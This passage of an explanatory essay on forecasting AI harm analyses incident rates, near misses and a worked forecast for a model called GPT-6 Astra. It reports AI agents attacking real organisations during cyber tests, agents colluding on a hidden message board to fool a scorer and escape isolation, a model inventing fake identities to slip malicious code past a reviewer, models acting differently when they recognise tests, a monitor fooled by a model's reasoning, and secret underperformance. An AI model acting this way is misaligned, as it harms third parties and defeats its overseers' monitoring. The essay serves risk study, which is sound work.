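The testers may never have seen a harmful reply, but they can predict that among 100,000 queries there will probably be one that produces such a reply about once in 50 tries. To estimate the chance of at least one harmful reply across all queries, they combine the individual probabilities:

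1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This total can be high even when no single query is very risky.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, mostly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both without safety training. When they used 900 queries to predict the riskiest of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86% of cases. Across all the combinations of test and deployment size they tried, they came that close in 72% of cases. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

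A factor of ten is a wide margin, and some misses were much larger. The average error across these settings was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. A forecast that uses only the ten highest scores is also sensitive to which queries happened to be in the test.

The researchers also tried the method on misaligned behaviour, such as seeking power or resisting shutdown, by varying the instructions given to a model before it answered multiple-choice questions. The average error there was only 5 percentage points, but a multiple-choice answer may not show what a model would do as an agent.

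In these experiments, the simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times as large as the tests. Going from 1,000 tests to a billion uses means extrapolating by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue that far but did not test it. They also assume that the same kinds of request appear in the same proportions in tests and in real use. Replayed conversations could come close to meeting this assumption for ordinary users.

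### Attackers who adapt and models that wait

Attackers break this assumption because they don't choose queries at random. After a refusal, they can reword the request or copy a method that worked for someone else. Even an attacker who only repeats the 2.1% query from the example has a 95% chance of getting a harmful reply within about 145 tries. For a determined attacker, an elicitation probability therefore indicates how much effort an attack will take more than whether it will succeed.

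Tests with persistent attackers give better evidence about this risk. OpenAI's Astra system card reports that average success in resisting prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that an agent reads) rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If attempts were independent and equally difficult, an attacker would need about 18 tries for an even chance of success at the first rate and about 330 at the second. OpenAI also tested Astra with attackers that adjusted their approach over several turns, and counted the model as successful only if it withstood every attempt allowed. This test is closer to real misuse, though real attackers may invent methods that OpenAI's test attackers did not.

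A model that behaves well only when tested poses a different problem, which more tests of the same kind don't solve. If the model recognises 98.9% of 1,000 tests and behaves perfectly in those, only about 11 tests show how it behaves when it thinks the conversation is real. By the rule of three, 11 tests without a failure leave failure rates of up to about 27% plausible. Jones and colleagues' method would also fail, since every query's elicitation probability would look close to zero.

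Replayed conversations are the better test here because GPT-5.2 labelled them as tests about as often as it did live traffic. But the conversations in that experiment were GPT-5.2's own. In a real forecast, a new model continues an older model's conversations, and a more capable model might detect that it didn't write the earlier replies. The new model might also misbehave only when it has a tool or level of access that the old conversations don't include.

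Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can test more directly whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to do this. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. If a model still rarely misbehaves after such an adjustment, that is much better evidence of how it will behave in use than an ordinary clean test result, provided the adjustment stopped it from recognising the test. If the model's weights are private, outsiders need the developer to run the experiment or give them access.

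## Incident reports and near misses

Incident reports record what AI systems have already done, so a forecaster who uses them doesn't have to judge whether a staged test resembles real use. Between January and July 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations or people during cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The testers had told the agents to attack other targets. None of the attacks came close to the harm that SB 53 describes.

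Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs that found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to an organisation's systems, or about one per 47,000 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute ran a cyber challenge 122 times and found unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of the runs, or about one in 12. The second rate is nearly 4,000 times the first, so a forecaster can't simply copy either one into a harm forecast.

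### Runs that could have gone wrong

Calculating an incident rate requires a consistent count of events and a measure of exposure (the number of runs, users or hours in which an incident could have happened). Anthropic's three incidents took place in six runs, so comparing runs with runs cuts the gap to a factor of about 1,900.

Most of the remaining gap probably comes from differences in how the runs were set up. AISI gave every agent access to the open internet and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without exceeding its limits. Anthropic also ran its models without classifiers, but its total of 141,006 counts every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The company has not published how many of those runs had both a working connection and a task that was hard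 to finish as intended. If only 73 did, six bad runs would give the same 8.2% rate that AISI found.

Incident counts also depend on which models were tested. Of AISI's 122 runs, 43 used Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 used GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, evidently across nine runs, and Sol took two in a single run. The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs.

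| Runs in the count | Bad runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's later, wider search | 7 | 1.5 per 100 million |
| 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review | 6 | 4.3 per 100,000 |
| 122 AISI runs, all models | 10 | 8.2% |
| 43 AISI runs with Mythos 5 | 9 | 21% |
| 150 runs of Mythos 5 in Anthropic's simulated copy of the incidents | 123 | 82% |

Anthropic could lower the first rate by adding more transcripts in which nothing could have gone wrong. The last rate is high partly because an automated auditor was trying to draw out bad behaviour. A harm forecast needs the rate under stated conditions and an estimate of how often those conditions will arise. If the rate stayed at 21%, about ten of 50 more runs of Mythos 5 like AISI's would include unsanctioned action. Customers can't buy the model in that configuration, so that rate is weak evidence about ordinary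 use.

Runs also differ in length. The seven Claude runs each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, which gave the model far more opportunity to go wrong than a test that takes minutes. A rate per hour would be fairer, but neither organisation has published one.

A report of no incidents is hard to interpret if it doesn't say how many runs were checked. METR (2026) reports that an initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, but doesn't give the number of runs. If 4.3 runs per 100,000 were bad, a scan would have a 96% chance of finding none in 1,000 runs, but only a 1.4% chance in 100,000. METR's finding could therefore be almost worthless or strongly reassuring, depending on the number of runs.

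### What public databases record

Public databases of AI incidents also don't measure exposure. The AI Incident Database, which the non-profit Partnership on AI launched in 2020, relies largely on news coverage and user-submitted reports. The OECD's incident monitor collects news articles automatically. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* used the AI Incident Database to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's weekly users grew from roughly 100 million in late 2023 to roughly 300 million in late 2024. If all AI use had grown that fast, incidents per user would have fallen by almost half. ChatGPT is only a rough guide, because many of the incidents involved other kinds of AI, but the example shows that the number of incidents can rise even when incidents per user fall.

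The entries are also incomplete. Paeth and colleagues reviewed more than 750 of them in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) and concluded that some uncertainty is unavoidable about an incident's cause, severity and extent, and about the system's technical details. A forecaster interested in one model may not be able to tell which version was involved.

Incidents that nobody reports are a bigger problem. Doctors report drug side effects largely voluntarily, and *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) found that a median of 94% went unreported across 37 studies. If reporting of AI incidents were equally poor, about 17 incidents would occur for each one reported. Nobody has a comparable estimate for AI, but the 2026 cases suggest that the press would miss many incidents. Anthropic's models had breached three organisations,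 and neither of the two that Anthropic reached had noticed.

### Late discovery and late disclosure

The dates below come from the developers' and AISI's own accounts.

| Case in 2026 | When it happened | When the tester noticed | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 attacks third parties | January | August | 9 September |
| Three other Claude incidents | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
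| OpenAI agents misuse an internal software server | From 8 May | Around 26 May | August |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data | 11 to 13 July | 19 to 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| Agents in AISI's test target real people | 25 to 28 July | 28 July | By 9 September |

A forecaster who counted published incidents on 1 July would have found none of these cases, although three of the five had already begun. Insurers face the same problem with accidents that have happened but have not yet led to claims, and they estimate the missing claims from past reporting delays. If only a quarter of recent AI incidents have become public, one known incident suggests about four in total.

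Most of the delay in disclosing the incidents at Anthropic came before anyone noticed them. The company published its first three within a week of finding them, but the earliest had happened about three months before. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack a day after linking its agents to the attack. But the public didn't learn of the server misuse in May for more than two months, even though OpenAI says an internal team saw some of it around the time agents first reached the internet that way.

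Attention also increases the number of reports. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin its review two days later, so the cluster of reports that summer partly reflects a new search for incidents. To find out whether incidents are becoming more frequent, a forecaster should sort them by the date they happened and allow for how thoroughly each period has been searched.

Even a deliberate search can miss incidents. Anthropic's first scan relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set that also involved internet access. The company found these transcripts, including the January incident, while assembling material for METR. It then searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and used Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged. Anthropic reports that this wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

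Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate how many animals two surveys both missed. If one search finds n₁ incidents, a second finds n₂, and m appear in both, the estimated total is n₁ × n₂ / m. Here that is 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which suggests that no incidents remain undiscovered. But the formula assumes that the two searches miss incidents independently, and AI models did much of the work in both. When Anthropic later ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning persuaded the monitor that the environment was simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Both searches could have missed an incident with similarly persuasive reasoning.

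### Updating a rate after three incidents

Once a forecaster has decided what counts as an incident and which runs count as exposure, the gamma-Poisson model combines the data with a prior. It assumes that incidents happen independently at a constant average rate, so the number in a given set of runs follows a Poisson distribution. The prior for the rate is a gamma distribution with two parameters, a and b, which act like a record of a incidents in b earlier runs. After k incidents in N new runs, the best estimate is:

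new rate = (a + k) / (b + N)

Suppose the forecaster had expected 1 incident per 100,000 runs and gave this belief as much weight as 50,000 runs of data. Then b is 50,000 and a is 0.5. Anthropic's first review adds three incidents in about 141,000 runs, so the updated estimate is 3.5/191,000, or about 1.8 per 100,000. The data alone would give 2.1. Three incidents still leave a wide 95% interval, from 0.4 to 4.2 per 100,000, with the upper end about ten times the lower.

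The forecaster can use this to predict future incidents. In another 100,000 runs under the same conditions, the expected number is 1.8 and the chance of at least one is:

1 − (191,000 / 291,000)^3.5 ≈ 77%

Anthropic has since paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and added monitors that can stop a run, so the chance should now be lower.

How the forecaster counts incidents affects the estimate as much as the prior does. Counting all six runs raises the estimate to 3.4 per 100,000, and treating the three incidents as a single failure lowers it to 0.8. The prior must also describe the same kind of run as the data. Combining this prior with AISI's 10 bad runs in 122 gives an estimate of 21 per 100,000, about 1/400 of the rate AISI observed. A prior for ordinary evaluation runs should have little weight when every run has open internet access and no classifiers.

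### Several incidents with one cause

The independence assumption is the weakest part of the calculation. All four Claude incidents happened in evaluations built by the same outside company. Each prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Four of the seven runs used the same scenario, and in those runs Claude attacked the same real company, which shared its name with the fictional target. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes this as a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four independent model failures.

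The misconfiguration explains the opportunity, but not what the models did with it. In July Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe that everything they reached was simulated. By September its researchers thought that Mythos 5 had been biased towards concluding this. They showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled only about 1% that way.

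The September analysis also weakened a reassuring finding from July, when Anthropic noted that the newest of the three models stopped its attack after it recognised that the target was real. When the researchers replayed that moment, the model continued the attack in most cases. The first report on an incident is often the least informed, so forecasters should expect to revise what they conclude from it.

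For forecasting, the Claude incidents count as roughly one containment failure and several observations of how the models behaved. If developers have now fixed the containment problem everywhere, another incident of this type is much less likely, but the models' tendency to continue an attack may be unchanged.

The Hugging Face attack involved far more agents but was still one event. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but about 1,200 communicated on an improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks they could not complete as intended and hoped to learn how to fool the benchmark's automated scorer.

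If OpenAI launched 30,000 agents, 700 attackers would be 2.3% of them, but this percentage is not the chance that an agent working alone would attack a company. One agent set up the main board, and another assigned work to hundreds of others. During the main period of the attack, over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board quickly joined in. Without the board, there might have been almost no attackers.

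The earlier formula for overlapping test scores, n / (1 + (n − 1)r), also applies to the 700 agents. If their decisions had a correlation of only 0.1, they would carry about as much information as ten independent decisions, and at 0.9, about as much as one. An estimate of how often such attacks happen should count this as one attack. The 700 agents are evidence about how large an attack can become and how readily an agent joins once others have started.

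These figures are approximate. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse about 1,300 long transcripts. They found errors in its work and say they cannot rule out that it misled them. But the attack counts as one event whether 600 or 800 agents took part.

Models can also behave alike because of something they share from training. OpenAI says that a message board first emerged in May and June, while it was training several research models, one of which later drove the attack. Agents may have learned during training to look for one another. If so, similar behavior by two models from that period counts for less than two independent pieces of evidence.

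### From a near miss to a chance of harm

None of these incidents caused a catastrophe, but a forecaster who records them all as zeros loses most of the information they contain. Serious nuclear reactor accidents are also too rare for counts alone to give a good estimate of risk. Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Accident Sequence Precursor programme has therefore studied lesser events at nuclear plants. Analysts take a model of how an accident could unfold, mark as failed whatever actually failed, and leave everything else at its normal chance of failing. They then calculate the probability that the event would have led to reactor core damage.

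The commission counts an event as a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a deep cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel. Nothing had burst, but analysts put the added chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000. Adding up these probabilities over many events and dividing by the years of reactor operation gives a rough accident rate, even if no accident has happened.

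The example below applies the same method to the 2026 cases. Its probabilities are invented, and the final event is damage of more than $1 billion.

| Precursor | What still had to happen | Chance of the final event |
|---|---|---|
| An agent in AISI's test proposes malicious code to an open-source project | A maintainer accepts it (20%), it spreads widely (5%), the damage passes $1 billion (1%) | 0.01% |
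| Mythos 5 publishes a malicious software package | It spreads widely before removal (2%), the damage passes $1 billion (1%) | 0.02% |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | They go on to disrupt many of its users (10%), the damage passes $1 billion (1%) | 0.1% |

Together these give 0.13%, the expected number of such catastrophes in a year that has these three precursors and no others. If half of all precursors go undetected, the figure doubles to 0.26%. The chances in the middle column are guesses, and if one is off by a factor of ten, so is that row's result. But researchers can study some of them, such as how often maintainers accept malicious code, without waiting for a catastrophe.

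The result also depends on which protections are in place. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic admits that its test environments had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment itself. Its released models have more layers. Anthropic ran its Claude Fable 5 classifiers on the three main incidents and found that they would have blocked all three. The classifier in Claude Code's automatic mode, which checks an agent's actions before they take effect, would have blocked two. If classifiers stop 95% of such conduct, the 0.02% in the second row becomes 0.001% for a released model. A forecast that includes the developer's own testing, where classifiers are off, should keep 0.02% for those runs.

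### Why a narrow escape feels reassuring

People often treat a near miss as proof that the system works. Dillon and Tinsley's *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008) found that people rated a space mission manager much the same whether the mission had escaped failure by luck or simply succeeded. In a simulated Mars rover mission, people who knew of earlier near misses took more risk than people who didn't. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people took fewer precautions when a near miss was described as a disaster that did not happen than when it was described as one that almost happened.

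A forecaster should use a near miss to update both how often an AI system attempts harm and how often its attempts succeed. When an AI agent tries to slip malicious code into a project and a maintainer refuses it, the forecaster learns that agents make such attempts and that the maintainer's check worked once. Suppose the forecaster had expected 0.1 attempts a year, with the weight of one year's data, and a 20% chance that an attempt succeeds, with the weight of five past attempts. That implies 0.02 successes a year. After a year with one failed attempt, the expected number of attempts rises to 1.1/2, or 0.55 a year, and the chance of success falls to 1/6. The expected number of successes is now about 0.09 a year, more than four times as high as before.

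A blocked attempt can justify lowering the forecast if attempts were already known to be common. Someone who had long expected ten attempts a year learns little from one more about how common they are, but does learn that the safeguard worked again.

The weeks before the Hugging Face attack show that an early warning can have little effect. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board and decided the evaluation could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the internal software server. It took the server offline, blocked the known routes and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. A day later, agents had started a new message board using a different method.

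OpenAI's report says that leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board at the time, perhaps because information had not reached them. It doesn't show that staff felt reassured because the first episode had done no outside damage. Either way, blocking one route did not change the agents' tendency to look for another. Forecasters should therefore lower their estimate of harm less for a repair that closes one route than for one that changes how the model behaves.

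METR classed two of its own security incidents in 2026 as near misses and spent more on security, although it believes that nobody obtained sensitive information. Both incidents involved outside attackers rather than AI agents. In March attackers stole a key for using public AI models, and in May others tried and failed to reach internal data.

### When people direct the attack

In the cases so far, the AI agents chose their real targets themselves, but other incidents begin with a person who wants to do harm. In November 2025, Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions in each campaign.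 The attackers had told Claude that it was doing defensive security testing.

This report is good evidence that Claude could do much of the work and that its safeguards failed against users who lied about their purpose. It is not evidence that Claude attacks organisations unprompted. Anthropic noted that Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings and claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, which is a reason to raise the capability estimate less than the headline figure alone would justify.

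For misuse, exposure is the number of capable groups that try it, which no developer knows. For a system's own unsanctioned actions, exposure is the number of runs or hours in which the system has the means to act. No single measure of exposure fits a total that combines both kinds of incident.

Suppose half of a 1% harm forecast comes from misuse and half from a system's own actions. If a forecaster doubles the misuse half because of the espionage report, the forecast rises to 1.5%. If the forecaster then doubles the other half because of the 2026 incidents, it rises to 2%. Part of each increase may reflect the same discovery, that current models are good at hacking. A forecaster who raised the capability estimate because of the espionage report should not raise it again in full because of the incidents.

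Misuse reports also depend on what a developer can see. Anthropic detected the campaign because the attackers were using its service. A group that runs an open-weight model on its own computers leaves no records with the developer.

### One model, one developer or all of them

An incident should raise the forecast of harm for every system that shares its cause. The best way to identify those systems is to put other models in the same situation. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari describes joint follow-up work by AISI and Anthropic, published in October. Anthropic replayed AISI's most serious run from a point before the attack. Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

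That is strong evidence of a fault in one model. The comparison probably overstates the difference somewhat, since the other models were continuing a transcript they had not written. Anthropic's earlier simulations, in which each model started from the beginning, had more mixed results.

| Model | Severely harmful act in a copy of the cyber incidents | Attempt to leave the test environment |
|---|---|---|
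| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 is far worse than the other models in the first column. In the second column, Anthropic calls it the model most likely to try to escape, but the company's chart shows a higher rate for Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company in four runs, has one of the lowest rates in the first column. It probably had an incident because it was run in the misconfigured environment, so the number of real incidents is a poor way to rank these models.

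The rates may not carry over to real systems. Whenever a model did something severely harmful in the first simulation, it had correctly judged the situation to be fake in some way. But AISI's follow-up gives a reason not to dismiss the results. Anthropic had reported in September that Mythos 5 mostly stood down when it received unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. In October, AISI found that the model often went ahead even after being told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test.

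Differences in training also help show which systems share the fault. Anthropic made two versions of Mythos 5 and trained only one on exercises that reward a model for accepting a legitimate obstacle instead of trying to get round it. It released the other version, partly because employees found it more usable, and now thinks leaving out the exercises was a mistake. This supports a larger increase in forecast harm for Mythos 5 than for later Claude models, whose training includes more of these exercises. The episode is also evidence about Anthropic, because its tests had shown only a small difference between the two versions and had not led it to expect misconduct this severe.

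Other evidence applies to the whole class of models. Kumari reports that other models also carried out unauthorised software attacks in AISI's simulations, and that Meta's Muse Spark was involved in a similar incident. Anthropic also built a simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack. None of the eight models in the table carried it out, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic deliberately trained to cheat on tasks did so in 38% of runs. Any developer whose training accidentally rewards cheating could produce a model with the same tendency.

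A forecaster can divide an update between these explanations. Suppose that an incident with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the forecast for Mythos 5 from 1% to 2.9%, and that every other model also started at 1%. After reading the follow-up work, the forecaster assigns a 60% chance that the cause is specific to Mythos 5, 25% that it affects all of Anthropic's models, and 15% that it affects every developer's. Another Claude model therefore has a 40% chance of sharing the cause, so its forecast rises to 0.4 × 2.9% + 0.6 × 1%, or about 1.8%. Another developer's model has a 15% chance, so its forecast rises to about 1.3%.

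These weights are much harder to set for the Hugging Face attack. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. METR and Redwood Research had agreed with OpenAI that their joint August investigation would not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. They also couldn't query the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI has said that a different internal model, from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, regained control of the software server on 19 July by using material that earlier agents had left there. This makes it less likely that the fault is confined to one model, but it doesn't show whether the second model would have started such an attack by itself.

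## Combining the evidence: a worked forecast for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, and the public evidence about it now includes nearly every kind discussed so far. A forecaster can use that evidence to estimate the probability that a court, a government or an independent investigation will find, by the end of 2027, that GPT-6 Astra was a substantial cause of a cyber incident that did more than $1 billion of damage, or killed or seriously injured more than 50 people.

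These are roughly SB 53's thresholds. The computer scientist Stephen Casper and his co-authors use the same ones to define a major AI-enabled terrorism incident, according to Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*

GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI launched on 5 November, counts as Astra for this question. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) describes it as an Astra model for vulnerability research. A stolen copy would also count, but GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor that AISI has already tested, does not. If an attack happened late in 2027, the question would probably still resolve as "no", because investigators would need months to establish which model the attackers had used.

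### A prior of 1%

Billion-dollar cyber incidents happened before AI could contribute much to them. The NotPetya malware did about $10 billion of damage in 2017, the 2024 attack on the American payments processor Change Healthcare cost its owner about $3 billion, and a British monitoring body estimated that the 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost £1.9 billion. That is at least three incidents in nine years, or about one every three years. At that rate, we would expect 0.44 incidents in the 16 months from Astra's release to the end of 2027.

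Suppose investigators would name an AI model as a substantial cause in 10% of these cases, and that the model would be Astra in 20% of those. The chance is then 0.44 × 0.1 × 0.2, or about 1%. Both percentages are guesses, and 20% may be too high for a closed model, since Casper expects most large incidents to come from open-weight models or poorly safeguarded closed ones. He also expects open models to match the cyber abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026, which would give attackers an alternative to Astra.

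A range of 0.3% to 3% covers most of the earlier estimates. Splitting the LEAP experts' forecast of a broader event across the leading systems gave 0.3% to 1.6% a year, and counting developers gave 2.9%.

The 1% describes a leading closed model with ordinary safeguards, before the forecaster learns anything else about it. The updates below also need three assumptions about where that 1% comes from:

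- People who misuse the model account for 70% of the risk, and the model's own unsanctioned actions for 30%.
- There is a 30% chance that the model can break into well-defended systems without a person guiding each step.
- A model without that ability carries a quarter of the risk, because it can still help with ordinary crime.

These assumptions and all the likelihood ratios that follow are illustrative. Readers who disagree with a number can replace it and repeat the multiplication.

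### Astra's abilities

Astra scored one or two points above the trend on Epoch's general index. The earlier calculation gave this a ratio between 1 and 1.65, depending on which slope the forecaster used. A ratio of 1.2 is reasonable and is equivalent to raising the chance that Astra has the dangerous ability from 30% to about 43%.

The Critical cyber rating is much more specific. Astra is the first model to receive it from OpenAI. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws* quotes the company as saying that the model can develop new exploits "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". OpenAI also published test results, which are stronger evidence of this than a precautionary rating alone would be. With its safeguards off, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on the harder ExploitGym, compared with 78.5% and 30.3% for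 GPT-5.6 Sol, as Finance.ua's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* reports. In another test, it found and exploited two previously unknown vulnerabilities.

AISI has since provided independent support. Its most demanding cyber range tests whether a model can carry out novel attacks on a hardened corporate network. Astra completed 11 tests before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), while GPT-5.6 Sol failed all of them.

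Together these results justify raising the chance that Astra has the ability to about 95%. If c is that chance, the risk relative to a model that certainly has the ability is:

c + 0.25 × (1 − c)

The formula gives 0.475 when c is 30% and 0.96 when c is 95%, so the Critical rating and the results behind it double the forecast. But Astra's place on the trend had already raised c to 43%, which gives 0.57. For someone who has counted the trend, the rating and results multiply the forecast by only 0.96/0.57, or 1.7.

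The plausible range for that second figure is about 1.1 to 3.2. A forecaster who already thought any given leading model of late 2026 had a 60% chance of having the ability would use a figure near 1.1. One who put the chance at 25%, and who thinks that models without the ability pose no risk of an incident this large, would use a figure near 3.2.

### Unrequested attacks in 29.2% of runs

AISI also tested whether Astra would attack targets nobody had asked it to attack. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Astra did so in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 6.3%.

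The test took place in a sandbox without internet access, and AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* describes the steps. AISI first gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts. Astra then proposed an attack outside the scope of the exercise, found a piece of third-party software and wrote malicious code for it. It persuaded the reviewer to accept the code by inventing identities, using some to submit harmless contributions and others to post supportive comments. In some runs it went ahead although its instructions said there was no internet connection. It justified its actions by claiming that the attack was harmless or that nobody had forbidden it.

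Dividing 29.2 by 6.3 gives 4.6, which compares two models in one test. It can't serve as a likelihood ratio, because many models that never cause a disaster might also do badly in that test. The result is also weak evidence of what human attackers will do with Astra, and they account for most of the forecast.

OpenAI's test gave the opposite ranking. OpenAI built the test after the Hugging Face attack to see whether a model would go beyond its authorised target. Finance.ua reports that Astra never did, while Sol did in 48% of runs without safeguards. OpenAI knew which fault it was trying to remove, so it may have trained Astra to avoid that kind of situation in particular. AISI's summary of failed attempts may also have made an unauthorised route more attractive. An independent test of a new scenario deserves more weight, but OpenAI's result is still a reason for restraint in changing the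 forecast.

Suppose the two tests together double the part of the risk that comes from Astra's own actions. The total risk rises from 0.7 + 0.3 = 1 to 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3, a ratio of 1.3. If the tests cancel out, the ratio is 1. If the risk from Astra's own actions rises by the full factor of 4.6, the ratio is 2.1.

Someone who had seen only the AISI result would also learn that Astra can carry out a long, deceptive attack. If that raised c from 30% to 70%, the ratio for the result alone would be about 2.1. A forecaster who has already counted the Critical rating knows Astra has this capability and should use 1.3.

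### Safeguards and restricted access

The public version of Astra refuses to write working exploits, but approved defenders can get more through OpenAI's Daybreak programme. OpenAI monitors the full sequence of actions in every external session where the model uses tools. Casper thinks that closed models with a complete set of safeguards, including filters and monitoring of users, are very, but not perfectly, secure against consistent misuse.

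The prior already includes ordinary safeguards, so only Astra's extra protection counts. Suppose it removes 70% of the remaining risk from misuse and 30% of the risk from the model's own actions. On its own, this would multiply the forecast by 0.42, or about 0.4. After the AISI result, more of the risk comes from Astra's own actions, which the safeguards reduce less, so the multiplier rises to 0.48, or about 0.5.

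Theft is the main reason for doubt, because a stolen copy would lack the safeguards. Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, said in November that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that they reached Slack or OpenAI's shared code. Access to code is not the same as access to a model's weights, but it makes it hard to be confident in a ratio as low as 0.2. The range is 0.2 to 0.9.

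### Other agents' incidents and three months of use

Astra took no part in the Hugging Face attack, but the attack is still some evidence about it, because OpenAI trained both Astra and the models involved, perhaps with similar methods. Yeni Şafak also reports that an experimental version of Astra gained administrator-level control of parts of OpenAI's infrastructure during internal testing, and that staff did not notice at once. This may be the server takeover of 19 July described earlier, so a forecaster should count the two accounts as one event until OpenAI says otherwise.

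On its own, this history would justify a ratio of about 1.7, partly because it shows that current models can hack real organisations. But the forecaster already knows that from the Critical rating. The history is also evidence of how OpenAI's models behave, but AISI tested Astra's behaviour directly. Nor are such incidents unique to OpenAI. According to the Harvard Gazette, agents from four developers breached hundreds of corporate and government systems in 2026. A ratio of 1.2 is therefore enough, with a range from 1 to 1.6.

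As of early December 2026, news outlets appear not to have attributed any damage on this scale to Astra. If the incident were equally likely in each of the 16 months, three months without it would have a likelihood ratio of 13/16, or 0.81. A ratio of 0.9 is more realistic because an incident in October might not yet have an official cause.

One discovery since release raises the forecast. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 5 November that Astra had underperformed on safety research tasks without saying so, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. At launch, OpenAI had described Astra hiding deliberate underperformance only in hostile scenarios that explicitly prompted it to evade control. The monitors' failure matters because the forecast has just relied on them as a safeguard. Secretly avoiding writing exploits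 does not in itself make a model more likely to cause a billion-dollar attack. A ratio of 1.1 for this finding almost exactly cancels the effect of the quiet months, so the ratio for the whole record is 1.0, with a range from 0.8 to 1.3.

### Counting the same discovery twice

The rule for combining two pieces of evidence, A and B, is:

ratio for A and B together = ratio for A × ratio for B given A

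The second term measures how much more probable B is in the dangerous case once the forecaster knows A. People get this term wrong when they use the ratio for B on its own, which is correct only if A and B are independent within each case.

| Evidence | Ratio on its own | Forecast if items were independent | Ratio given the rows above | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | | 1% | | 1% |
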